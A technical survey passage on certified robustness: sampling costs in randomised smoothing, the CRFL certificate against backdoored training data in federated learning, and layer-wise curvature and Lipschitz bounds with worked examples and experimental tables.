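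Higher derivatives would help further in principle. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives of g at a single point determine g everywhere, so someone who knew them all could work out exactly where the vote share stays above one half. But they give no practical way to estimate derivatives beyond the gradient.

### Attempts to reduce the sampling cost

Recent work has focused on the vote share. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the usual practice of replacing p_B with 1 − p certifies nothing when the winner has less than half the votes. With shares of 0.45 and 0.20 for the top two classes, the original formula still gives a radius of 0.36σ. The difference matters most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more classes.

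The sampling procedure has changed little. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the typical procedure as a small pilot sample followed by a much larger one, and proposes a faster alternative. *RRISE* (2026) attributes the heavy computation to the need for a new estimate of p for each input, and investigates whether certificates can share information between inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that require less computation and have marginal guarantees. In statistics, a marginal guarantee holds on average over randomly drawn inputs, which is weaker than a separate guarantee for each one.

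## The backdoor certificate that named the open question (2021)

CRFL, Xie and colleagues' 2021 defence against altered training data, adds noise to the model's parameters rather than to test inputs. The proof uses the data constant L_Z to bound how far altered data can move the parameters, which is needed to compare the size of the noise with the size of the attack.

### Federated learning and the attack

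In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to the clients, such as banks or hospitals. Each client trains the model for a few steps and returns the change in the parameters. The server then applies the average change to the model. The server can't inspect the training data because the data never leave the clients.

This makes it easy to plant a backdoor. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious bank that sets the number of mortgage accounts to 10 in some of its records and labels them "Charged Off", meaning the lender has given up on the debt. Other banks that use the shared model then turn away good borrowers who have 10 mortgage accounts.

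CRFL assumes that R of the clients are malicious and that they all attack in the same round. Each attacker alters some of its training examples, trains on them and may multiply its update by a large factor before returning it, so that honest clients' updates don't outweigh it. In all other rounds, the attackers behave like honest clients.

### Clipping, noise and a vote

The server adds two steps to ordinary federated training. After averaging the updates, it clips the model by shrinking the vector of all parameters to length ρ if the vector is longer than that. It then adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients for the next round.

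After the last round, the server clips the model and makes many noisy copies of it. Each copy classifies the test input, and the class with the most votes wins. Let p_A be the winner's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's. As in randomised smoothing, the server has to estimate these shares from a finite number of copies. It can reuse the same copies for every test input because the noise is in the model.

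### How far altered data can move the model

The proof follows two training runs that differ only in the attackers' data. Suppose a malicious client trains on batches of n examples and changes q examples in each batch, each by a vector δ that covers both features and label. By the definition of L_Z, the gradient for an altered example changes by at most L_Z·‖δ‖, so the batch's average gradient changes by at most (q/n)·L_Z·‖δ‖. One training step with learning rate η therefore moves the two runs apart by at most η times that amount.

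The next step starts from two slightly different models, whose gradients would differ even on identical data. Xie and colleagues prevent this difference from widening the gap by assuming that the loss is convex in the parameters, that its gradient changes with the parameters at a rate of at most β, and that η is at most 1/β. Under these conditions, a gradient step on the same data never moves two models further apart. After k steps, the gap is at most k·η·(q/n)·L_Z·‖δ‖.

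The client multiplies its update by s, and the server gives the client a weight c in the average. The attack therefore moves the averaged model by at most a·L_Z·‖δ‖, where a is the attack factor:

a = c · s · k · η · (q/n).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | client's weight in the average | 0.01 |
| s | factor by which the client scales its update | 10 |
| k | training steps in the round | 20 |
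| η | learning rate | 0.01 |
| q/n | altered share of each batch | 0.05 |
| a | attack factor, the product of the above | 0.001 |

This bound is zero when δ is zero, however large s is. So it can only compare two runs in which the attackers scale their updates equally, one on clean data and one on altered data, and it does not cover harm from the scaling alone.

### From a shifted model to a stable vote

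Noise makes a small shift harder to detect. Xie and colleagues measure how detectable the shift remains with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart. For two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ and centres Δ apart, it equals Δ²/(2σ²). Their theorem uses an upper bound four times as large, 2Δ²/σ².

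Later rounds can only reduce the divergence. Clipping brings both models within ρ of the origin, so they are at most 2ρ apart before the server adds noise. The two noisy distributions then overlap at least a little, and each round multiplies the divergence by at most

2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1,

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. If ρ = σ, the factor is 0.68, and ten rounds cut the divergence by a factor of about 45.

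In practice, the factor is almost always 1. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so adding noise of standard deviation σ to each one produces a noise vector with a typical length of about 89σ. Even with ρ = 2σ, where the factor is 0.954, the noise would be about 44 times as long as the clipped parameter vector and would overwhelm the model. With ρ = 10 and σ = 0.01, the factor equals 1 to any practical precision.

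The last step concerns the vote. The vote shares on clean and altered data cannot diverge more than the models themselves, and the winner can change only if the shares reach a tie. The smallest divergence that allows a tie is

−ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

Suppose the top two classes have shares of 0.7 and 0.1, and all other classes combined have 0.2. The nearest tie has shares of 0.363, 0.363 and 0.274, and its divergence from the original shares is 0.316. The prediction can't change as long as the divergence between the models stays below 0.316.

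The last two steps do not match. The reduction over later rounds applies to the distribution of models over all the noise that training might have drawn, but the server votes with noisy copies of the one model it trained, so the votes reflect only the last round's noise. A convex loss avoids this problem. If both runs draw the same noise in the earlier rounds, training on clean data, averaging and clipping never move them further apart. The last round's noise then gives the same guarantee without any reduction from later rounds, provided that σ is the same in every round.

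### The certified radius

Putting the steps together gives the largest change to each altered training example that provably leaves the prediction on a fixed test input unchanged:

radius = (σ / L_Z) · √( −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) / (2 · R · (a₁² + … + a_R²) · κ) ).

Here a₁ to a_R are the attack factors of the R malicious clients, σ is the noise in the round of the attack, and κ is the product of the factors 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 over all later rounds. The radius is proportional to 1/L_Z because L_Z multiplies ‖δ‖ in the first step and no later step changes that relation.

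For one attacker with a = 0.001, noise of 0.01, vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, and κ = 1, the radius is

(0.01 / L_Z) · √(0.316 / (2 × 0.001²)) ≈ 3.97 / L_Z.

If L_Z is 11, the radius is 0.36. If the best available bound on L_Z is 2,000, it is 0.002.

If the label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, moving the 1 to another class changes the vector by a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Any radius below 1.41, including 0.36, therefore covers no attack that relabels the altered examples, as most backdoor attacks do.

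The radius also depends on the number and strength of the attackers. With two equally strong attackers instead of one, it halves. If a single attacker scales its update by 100 instead of 10, so that it outweighs all the other clients, the radius falls to a tenth. The server can't observe what share of its data a client altered or how much it scaled its update, so it has to assume limits on both, and the certificate is only as reliable as those assumptions.

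More votes increase the radius only slightly. If all 1,000 noisy copies agree, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a winner's share of at least 0.941 and a runner-up's share of at most 0.059, each with a 0.1% chance of error. The radius is then 6.1/L_Z.

Some of the looseness comes from the divergence argument rather than from L_Z. For a convex loss, the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies directly to the parameters. With vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, it guarantees that the prediction stays the same under any parameter shift shorter than 0.90σ, while the divergence argument guarantees this only for shifts shorter than 0.40σ. Using the direct formula would raise the radius in the example from 3.97/L_Z to 9.0/L_Z, a small gain compared with the factor of 180 between an L_Z of 11 and one of 2,000.

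### The remark and the one case with a formula

Xie and colleagues remark that computing this constant efficiently for general neural networks is an open question, especially when the data have many dimensions. They give a closed form only for multi-class logistic regression, which is a single affine layer followed by softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities:

L_Z = √(2 + 2ρ + ρ²),

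where ρ limits the length of the parameter vector. A limit of 10 gives 11.05, hence the value of 11 used above.

The formula depends on the size of the parameters but not the size of the data, and it can't hold for all data. If x is the feature vector, y the label vector and p the vector of predicted probabilities, the loss gradient with respect to the weights is the matrix (p − y)xᵀ. Changing only the label from y₁ to y₂ changes this matrix by ‖y₁ − y₂‖·‖x‖, so L_Z is at least ‖x‖, whatever the weights.

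The formula is a valid bound for features of length at most 1, because the features then contribute at most 1 + ρ and the label at most 1, which together give the closed form √((1 + ρ)² + 1). Raw pixel vectors are much longer. An image with D pixel values between 0 and 1 can have length up to √D, which is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for the colour images of CIFAR-10. The average MNIST image has length 9.21. With ρ = 10, the closed form is too small for any image longer than 11.05.

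Allowing for the length B of the features gives a bound that holds in general (leaving out biases):

L_Z ≤ √((√2 + ρB/2)² + B²).

With ρ = 10 and B = 28, this is 144, and the radius in the example falls from 0.36 to 0.028. Dividing every image by 28 would make the closed form valid again, but the weights would have to be 28 times larger to produce the same scores, and the clipping limit would have to allow weights that large.

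The limit ρ also needs a margin, because clients start from a model to which the server has added noise after clipping, and then train it without clipping. With σ = 0.01, the noise typically adds at most 0.9 to the parameter norm of a logistic regression model for MNIST, which would raise the closed form from 11.05 to about 11.9. The distance the parameters move during local training must be added to this margin.

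### Experiments with logistic regression

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on three datasets: LOAN, loan records used to predict a loan's status; MNIST, images of handwritten digits; and EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters. They used logistic regression for all three. It has a convex loss and a known L_Z, so it meets both assumptions that deep networks do not.

They measured the share of test inputs whose prediction they could certify at a given radius, and the share whose certified prediction was also correct. They described the results as the first benchmark for certified robustness against backdoors in federated learning. Noise in the parameters creates the same trade-off between radius and accuracy as noise in the inputs.

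The experiments show that the defence can work when its assumptions hold, but they give no evidence about deep networks. This is a serious limit even for handwritten digits, because logistic regression usually classifies about 92% of MNIST test images correctly, while the convolutional networks that Sinha and colleagues trained all exceeded 99%.

### What enters L_Z in a network with one hidden layer

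The product rule shows what a bound on L_Z has to contain once there is a hidden layer. Take a two-class network with score f(x) = v·tanh(Wx) and the usual logistic loss. Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The gradient with respect to the hidden weights W is

e · (v ⊙ tanh′(Wx)) xᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The input x affects all three factors: the error e, the slopes of the neurons and x itself. Each contributes one term to the rate at which the gradient changes as the features change.

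| What changes with x | Bound on its term | With ‖v‖ = 1 and ‖W‖ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| the error e | ¼·‖v‖²·‖W‖·‖x‖ | 0.75·‖x‖ |
| the slopes of the neurons | 0.770·‖v‖·‖W‖·‖x‖ | 2.31·‖x‖ |
| x itself | ‖v‖ | 1 |

The input Hessian of this network contains the second derivative of tanh, which is at most 0.770, multiplied by two factors of the hidden weights. In the mixed derivative, the data replaces one of those factors. A penalty that keeps the weights small therefore reduces both constants, but L_Z also includes a factor for the length of the data, which M lacks.

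For the weights in the table, the bound is 3.06·‖x‖ + 1:

| Data | Greatest length of x | Bound on L_Z | Radius in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| features scaled to length 1 | 1 | 4.1 | 0.98 |
| MNIST pixels | 28 | 87 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10 pixels | 55 | 171 | 0.023 |

These figures cover only the hidden weights and assume that the attacker doesn't change the labels. Including the output weights and the labels would increase L_Z. The radii also ignore the convexity assumption, which this network doesn't satisfy.

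The mixed derivative can grow with ‖x‖, so that factor is not just an artefact of the bounding method. In the earlier example of a single neuron tanh(wx), the data constant was 1 for every w because a large x pushes the neuron to the flat part of its curve. With a bias or several inputs, however, an input with a large norm can leave the neuron at the point where it curves most, and the mixed derivative then grows in proportion to ‖x‖.

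Deeper networks add more factors to each term. The gradient for any layer is a product of the signal propagated back from the output and the activations from the layer below, and both depend on x through the weights of other layers. Applying the product rule at every layer and replacing each factor by its norm gives a finite bound for any smooth feedforward network, as long as the parameters and the data are bounded. The open question is therefore whether anyone can efficiently compute a bound small enough to use.

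Clipping limits only the overall length of the parameter vector. If that length is at most 10, the product of the layer norms is largest when all layers have the same norm, and it can reach 50 for two layers, 625 for four and 100,000 for ten. The bound on L_Z contains products of this kind, and each of them divides the radius.

No method is likely to compute L_Z exactly and efficiently for all networks. Suppose that training adjusts only one last weight u, which multiplies a finished score g(x), and that the output u·g(x) is also the loss. The gradient with respect to u is g(x), so L_Z is the Lipschitz constant of g when the labels are fixed. Computing that constant is NP-hard for two-layer tanh networks, as explained earlier. This case is contrived and is little guide to typical networks, but every network multiplies by weights, so L_Z avoids the difficulty that blocked a similar argument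 for M.

### Why knowing L_Z would not be enough

Even an exact value of L_Z would not extend CRFL's proof to deep networks, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters. For example, changing the signs of both v and w leaves the function v·tanh(wx) the same, so two opposite settings can fit the data equally well. Their average is v = w = 0, where the output is always zero. A convex loss would be no higher at the average than at the two settings, yet a network that always outputs zero usually fits much worse.

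Without convexity, a training step can stretch an existing gap between two models by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ. After k steps, the bound on the gap then contains

((1 + ηβ)^k − 1) / (ηβ)

in place of k. For the earlier example, with 20 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 and L_Z = 11, the consequences depend on β:

| β | Replacement for k = 20 | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 57 | 0.13 |
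| 100 | about 1 million | 0.000007 |

This applies only to the round of the attack. If the earlier noise is held fixed, as the vote over copies of a single model seems to require, the gap can keep growing in later rounds. With β = 10, each further round of 20 steps can multiply the gap by 6.7, until clipping caps it at 2ρ.

A version of CRFL for deep networks would therefore need a bound on β as well. β comes from differentiating twice with respect to the parameters, so it is neither M nor L_Z. In *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters*, Patil, Fallin and colleagues (2025) derive closed-form bounds on this second derivative for the output of a fully connected network of any depth. They work on control systems, where stability proofs had often assumed such bounds without giving a formula. The bounds require activations with bounded first and second derivatives,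 such as tanh, sigmoid and smooth relatives of ReLU like Swish.

No single β holds for all parameters. For example, the second derivative of v·tanh(wx) with respect to w is v·x²·tanh″(wx), which grows with v. Patil and colleagues therefore state their bounds in terms of the norms of the weight matrices, which clipping would limit.

The bounds also grow with the square of the input's length. One hidden tanh neuron with an output weight of 1 has a second derivative of up to 0.770·‖x‖² with respect to its weights, or about 604 for an all-white MNIST image. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gap between two models could therefore grow sevenfold in one step. A smaller learning rate would slow this growth, but training would need more steps.

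The printed bound on second derivatives needs a small correction. It can be too small when a weight matrix has norm below 1, because it includes the norm of a matrix that differentiation removes. For v·tanh(wx) with v = 0.1 and w = 0, the formula gives a tenth of the true mixed derivative in v and w. Using upper bounds of at least 1 on the matrix norms and activation slopes avoids the problem.

### Reducing the attackers' weight instead

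With one attacker, the radius depends on L_Z and the attack factor a in the same way, so halving the attacker's weight in the average lengthens the radius as much as halving L_Z. Zhou and colleagues try to reduce that weight. They argue that if a server only clips and adds noise, it acts after the attackers have damaged the average, and that clipping may miss an attacker who makes small changes to the parameters.

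Their server first compares the clients' accumulated updates. Malicious clients pursue the same goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than the updates of honest clients with different data do. The server therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. It then replaces the average with a weighted geometric median, which is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates. A few extreme updates can't move this point far. Finally, the server clips the result and adds Gaussian noise, as in CRFL.

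Zhou and colleagues prove a larger certified radius for this combination and report that it is more robust than earlier methods when predicting loan status. The radius depends on the number of malicious clients and on how similar their updates are. They acknowledge that similarity checks are weak because attackers usually disguise themselves as honest clients. A single attacker has no accomplice to resemble, and several attackers can deliberately make their updates differ.

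## Curvature bounds composed layer by layer (2022–2024)

Singla and Feizi's bound applies to fully connected networks with a single output, and it becomes very loose as depth increases. Later researchers looked for ways to bound each layer separately and then combine the results. These methods also work for convolutional networks and networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

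### Curvature relative to slope

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, start from a problem with the Hessian norm as a measure of how nonlinear a network is. Dividing a function by 10 also divides its Hessian by 10, although the function bends no less in relation to its slope. They therefore use the normalised curvature

‖Hessian‖ / (‖gradient‖ + ε),

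where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

For functions of one variable, normalised curvature splits neatly into layers. If f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), then

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′)·f₁′ + (f₃″/f₃′)·f₂′·f₁′.

Each term contains one layer's ratio and the slopes of the layers before it. The slopes of later layers cancel. Limiting the ratio of each activation function and the slope of every layer is enough to keep the total small.

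Srinivas and colleagues state a similar bound for layers with many neurons, with an extra factor for each layer's width. That bound can fail because the neurons' contributions can cancel in the gradient without cancelling in the Hessian. For example, the function s(x) − ½·s(2x), where s is softplus, has zero gradient and a second derivative of −¼ at x = 0. Its normalised curvature there is 0.25/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, but the layer formula gives less than 5. Limiting the formula's factors during training is therefore a heuristic for reducing normalised curvature, although it does bound the ordinary Hessian.

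### Layers with adjustable curvature

Softplus with sharpness β is ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, and the ratio of its second derivative to its slope is always below β, so a small β should give low curvature. But its value at zero is (ln 2)/β, which becomes very large as β shrinks, and stacking n softplus functions raises the value at zero to ln(n + 1)/β.

Srinivas and colleagues remove this problem by subtracting ln 2/β, so the function always passes through the origin. Their centred softplus approaches the straight line x/2 as β falls towards zero and approaches ReLU as β grows. The network learns a separate β for each activation layer during training.

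Srinivas and colleagues divide the weights of each fully connected or convolutional layer by the layer's norm, so that its Lipschitz constant is 1. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation, so a channel that hardly varies gets a very steep slope. When they forced this slope down to 1 as well, training usually diverged or failed to start. They instead cap it at a value γ, which training also adjusts.

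The training penalty adds up the β values and the logarithms of the γ values, each with its own weight. Penalizing the full bound would involve the product of the γ values, which grows exponentially with depth. The penalty requires no second derivatives of the network and doesn't depend on the training images.

### Low curvature without a certificate

The main experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. The table's gradient and curvature columns are averages over test images, and the attacks change an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1.

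| Training | Accuracy | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 77.3% | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 39.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 61.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 63.4% | 350 |
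| CURE | 76.5% | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 | 64.7% | 500 |

The low-curvature design cut the Hessian norm by a factor of about five with almost no loss of accuracy, but by itself it barely improved resistance to attack. Most of the gain in resistance came from the gradient penalty. A simpler baseline, ordinary softplus with weight decay (which penalises large weights), did just as well on curvature. It reached a normalised curvature of 70.4 and an accuracy of 77.4% in the same time as standard training.

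Gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. The gap in norms is a reason to distrust methods such as CURE that penalise curvature only at the training examples. But the test averages are not upper bounds either, and Srinivas and colleagues tested robustness only with attacks.

### The composition rule

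Entesari and colleagues prove upper bounds that can be used in certificates. They bound how fast the Jacobian changes instead of working with the third-order tensor of second derivatives, whose norm is hard to compute.

Let h(x) = f(g(x)), where g is the inner function and f the outer one. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of h at x is Df(g(x))·Dg(x), where D stands for the Jacobian. Subtracting the Jacobian at another input y, and adding and subtracting Df(g(x))·Dg(y), gives

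Dh(x) − Dh(y) = Df(g(x))·[Dg(x) − Dg(y)] + [Df(g(x)) − Df(g(y))]·Dg(y).

The norm of the first product is at most L_f·M_g·‖x − y‖, where M_g is the curvature constant of g. In the second product, g moves the point at which Df is evaluated by at most L_g·‖x − y‖, so Df changes by at most M_f times that distance. Multiplying by Dg(y) contributes another factor of L_g. Therefore

M_h ≤ L_f·M_g + M_f·L_g².

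The curvature of f(g(x)) is at most the maximum slope of f times the maximum curvature of g, plus the maximum curvature of f times the square of the maximum slope of g. For tanh(10x), with g(x) = 10x and f = tanh, this rule gives 0.770 × 10² = 77, which is exact. For tanh(tanh(x)), it gives 1.54, the same overestimate as Singla and Feizi's formula.

Applying the rule to one layer after another gives a recursion. Suppose the first k layers together have Lipschitz constant at most L_k and curvature constant at most M_k. If the next layer has Lipschitz constant s and curvature constant c, then

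M_(k+1) = s·M_k + c·L_k²,

starting from M₀ = 0 and L₀ = 1.

### How the bound grows with depth

If every layer has Lipschitz constant s and curvature constant 1, and L_k is the product s^k, the bound after K layers is

s^(K−1)·(s^K − 1)/(s − 1),

or simply K when s = 1.

| Layers | s = 1 | s = 1.1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 12.4 | 2,016 |
| 20 | 20 | 350 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |

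The calculation needs only matrix norms, so it takes little compute even for inputs with thousands of coordinates. The first layer of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network in the paper maps 3,072 inputs to 1,024 neurons, and one round of power iteration on its weight matrix takes about 6.3 million multiplications. At least for feedforward networks with smooth activations, the obstacle is that the bound on M can be far too large, rather than the difficulty of computing it.

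In the s = 1 column, the recursion just adds up the layers' curvature constants, which is why Entesari and colleagues recommend 1-Lipschitz layers. For the earlier margin of 2 and gradient length of 1, a curvature bound of 2,016 certifies a radius of 0.044, and a bound of 6 certifies 0.67.

However, 1-Lipschitz layers also improve the certificate that ignores curvature. The difference between two scores of such a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, so a margin of 2 certifies a radius of 1.41 without any bound on M. By the condition given earlier, the curvature radius would be larger only if M were below about 0.59. This threshold is inversely proportional to the margin, so it rises to 11.7 at a margin of 0.1, where a bound of 6 on M increases the radius from 0.071 to 0.081. Curvature bounds are therefore most likely to help a 1-Lipschitz network on inputs with small margins.

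### Tighter slopes through the loop transformation

The recursion squares L_k, so overestimating L_k by a factor of 3 can overestimate the curvature bound by a factor of 9. To reduce this error, Entesari and colleagues use LipLT, which Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*.

A layer with a skip connection has the form Hx + Gφ(Wx), where H, G and W are matrices and φ is the activation function. The simplest bound on its Lipschitz constant is ‖H‖ + ‖G‖·‖W‖ when the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1. This ignores the fact that the slope can't be negative. LipLT splits φ(z) into z/2 and a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½, then adds the z/2 part to the linear path. The bound becomes

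‖H + ½GW‖ + ½·‖G‖·‖W‖,

which is never larger than the first. For the layer x − 2·tanh(x), the simple bound is 1 + 2 = 3. The transformation gives |1 − 1| + 1 = 1, which is exact because the slope ranges from −1 to 1. Over six such layers, the product of the simple bounds is 729, while the product of the transformed bounds is 1.

For deeper networks, LipLT also takes account of how consecutive weight matrices line up. Write Ĥ for each layer's transformed linear part, H + ½GW, and number the layers from 0. The bound for the first k + 1 layers is then

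L_(k+1) = ‖Ĥ_k ⋯ Ĥ₀‖ + ½·Σ ‖Ĥ_k ⋯ Ĥ_(j+1)·G_j‖·‖W_j‖·L_j,

with the sum running over j from 0 to k. (For j = k, the product in front of G_j is empty.) The improvement comes from the misalignment between layers, which the product of norms ignores.

In the two-neuron ReLU network used earlier, the product of the weight matrices is 1, but the product of their norms is √10, or about 3.16. LipLT's bound is ½ + ½·√10, or about 2.08. LipSDP's bound is 2, and the true value is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues describe LipLT as less accurate than LipSDP but usable on much larger networks. LipLT doesn't improve on the product of norms when the layers are aligned. For example, in a chain of single neurons with positive weights, each of slope 2, its bound for six layers is still 64, so the curvature bound in the depth example would stay at 2,016.

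### The curvature of a single layer

The recursion also needs a curvature constant c for each layer. The layer's Jacobian is H + G·diag(φ′(Wx))·W, where diag(…) is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. Only the slopes depend on the input, so c is at most

β·‖G‖·‖W‖·(length of the longest row of W),

where β is now the largest absolute value of φ″, such as 0.770 for tanh.

This formula combines the norm of the whole matrix with the length of a single row, even if they belong to different neurons. To tighten it, Entesari and colleagues write the entries of the Jacobian as one long vector. The result has the same form as an ordinary network layer with φ′ as its activation function, so methods for bounding ordinary Lipschitz constants, including LipSDP, apply to it. For a layer without a skip connection, LipSDP here has the closed-form solution β·‖TW‖, where T is a diagonal matrix of the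 row lengths of W, so it needs no semidefinite solver.

Suppose a tanh layer has one neuron with weights (2, 0) and nine neurons with weights (0, 1). The norm of W is 3 and its longest row has length 2, so the first formula gives 0.770 × 6, or 4.62. The second gives 0.770 × 4, or 3.08, which is the true constant. The first formula is too large because W stretches inputs most along the direction of the nine short rows, which is perpendicular to the longest row.

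Entesari and colleagues compared the complete bound with Singla and Feizi's on a six-layer MNIST network trained for low curvature. They computed both sets of certificates with Singla and Feizi's procedure, so only the bound on M differed. The complete bound gave larger certified radii.

### Constants anchored at one input

A certificate concerns one input x, so it doesn't need a constant that holds for every pair of points. The anchored Lipschitz constant of f at x is the smallest number for which

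‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_f(x)·‖y − x‖ for all y.

For tanh at x = 2, the anchored constant is about 0.582, compared with a global constant of 1. This is the slope of the steepest line from that point on the curve to any other, which touches the curve near y = −0.77. It is much larger than the slope of tanh at 2, which is 0.071, because it also covers moves into the steep part of the curve. Since y can be any point, the certificate isn't confined to a region around x, unlike one based on a local constant.

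Applying the same definition to the gradient gives an anchored input-gradient constant. For tanh at 2, this constant is about 0.50, compared with 0.770 globally. If tanh(x) is the margin, the decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 2 away. The four possible certificates are then as follows.

| Certificate | Global constant | Anchored constant |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz radius | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| Curvature radius | 1.49 | 1.83 |

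The composition rule has an anchored version:

M_h(x) ≤ L_f·M_g(x) + M_f(g(x))·L_g(x)·‖Dg(x)‖.

One of the two factors of L_g is now the actual Jacobian norm at x, which software can compute. The factor L_f stays global because the perturbed input may be anywhere, so some of the growth with depth remains.

The anchored constants of tanh have no closed form, so Entesari and colleagues compute them numerically on a grid of points and look them up. A strict certificate would have to round these values up between grid points. On MNIST networks of different depths, the anchored bounds on both L_f and M were much smaller on average than the global ones. But the anchored bounds have to be recomputed for every image.

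### Proving that an attack exists

A bound on M can also show that a prediction is not robust. Moving a distance t directly against the gradient lowers the margin by at least g·t − (M/2)·t², where g is the gradient's length. If g² is at least 2·M·margin, the margin must reach zero within a distance of

(g − √(g² − 2·M·margin)) / M.

Entesari and colleagues call this an attack certificate. With a margin of 0.08, a gradient length of 1 and M = 6, the attack certificate is 0.133 and the certified radius is 0.067, so the true distance to the boundary lies between them.

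They tested this on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network that classified 56.19% of test images correctly. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, robustness certificates covered 47.16% of all test images. Attack certificates proved that another 6.45% were classified correctly but not robustly, so the true robust accuracy lies between 47.16% and 49.74%. An actual attack lowered the upper limit to 48.46%, the share of images still classified correctly under it. Attack certificates were available for only 808 of the 10,000 images, because the condition on g fails when the margin or the curvature bound is large.

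### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The main experiment adds the bound on M to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty's weight increases when training accuracy is above 60% and decreases when it is below. The comparison includes certified radius maximisation (CRM), a training method by Fazlyab and colleagues that penalises small Lipschitz radii, and SLL, a 1-Lipschitz layer with a skip connection. The last three columns give certified accuracy against perturbed test inputs at three Euclidean radii.

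| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, six convolutional | Standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Six layers, fully connected | Standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
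| Four layers, 1-Lipschitz | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty gave higher certified and clean accuracy than CRM on both ordinary networks. The fully connected network's clean accuracy was also slightly higher than with standard training. But the convolutional network's clean accuracy was almost 19 percentage points lower than with standard training, which removed the advantage that convolutional networks normally have on images.

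For the 1-Lipschitz network, the penalty raised certified accuracy by 5.1 points at the largest radius but only 1.6 at the smallest, and it lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points. Part of the gain may come from the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness rather than from curvature specifically. A fairer test would compare the two networks at equal clean accuracy, for example by training the SLL network for larger margins until its clean accuracy also fell to 53.2%.

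### Newer 1-Lipschitz networks

The SLL network in the table has only about a million parameters, so its results understate what 1-Lipschitz networks can achieve. Brau and colleagues' 2026 tutorial describes several newer constructions. BRO layers use matrices that reflect the input and so preserve its length exactly. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with an operation that rotates the channels, shifts the pixels and then reverses the rotation. Its optimiser keeps the rotation matrices orthogonal at every training step.

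The tutorial does not rank these designs because the best choice depends on the available memory, the architecture and the target radius. The 2024 experiment leaves open whether a curvature penalty would improve the newer designs. The penalty would require a smooth activation, but the SLL formula in the tutorial uses ReLU, for which M is infinite. Tanh could replace ReLU without breaking the 1-Lipschitz property, though accuracy might fall.

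Certifying the newer 1-Lipschitz networks is much simpler than computing curvature certificates, because it needs only the margin from one forward pass, while the curvature radius also requires the gradient for each rival class. But these networks must be trained to produce large margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss can have valid certificates that are close to zero.

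Neither approach covers standard transformers. An attention layer multiplies functions of the input together, so its slope has no upper limit over all inputs, but the composition rule requires a finite L. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Bounds for particular architectures in 2026

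Two recent papers derive Hessian bounds for networks with a special structure. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study networks of 1-Lipschitz layers. They aim to prove that a controller stabilises a physical system, such as a pendulum, rather than to certify image classifiers.

For an L-layer network with a linear last layer and orthogonal weights, they prove that the Hessian norm of any single output is at most

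γ^(3/2)·β·(L − 1),

where γ is the Lipschitz constant chosen for the whole network and β is again the largest absolute value of the activation's second derivative. With tanh, six layers and γ = 1, this is 3.85, the same value that the recursion gives when it uses the LipSDP formula for each layer. The power 3/2 arises because the network multiplies both its input and its output by √γ. Raising γ from 1 to 4 therefore makes the bound eight times as large.

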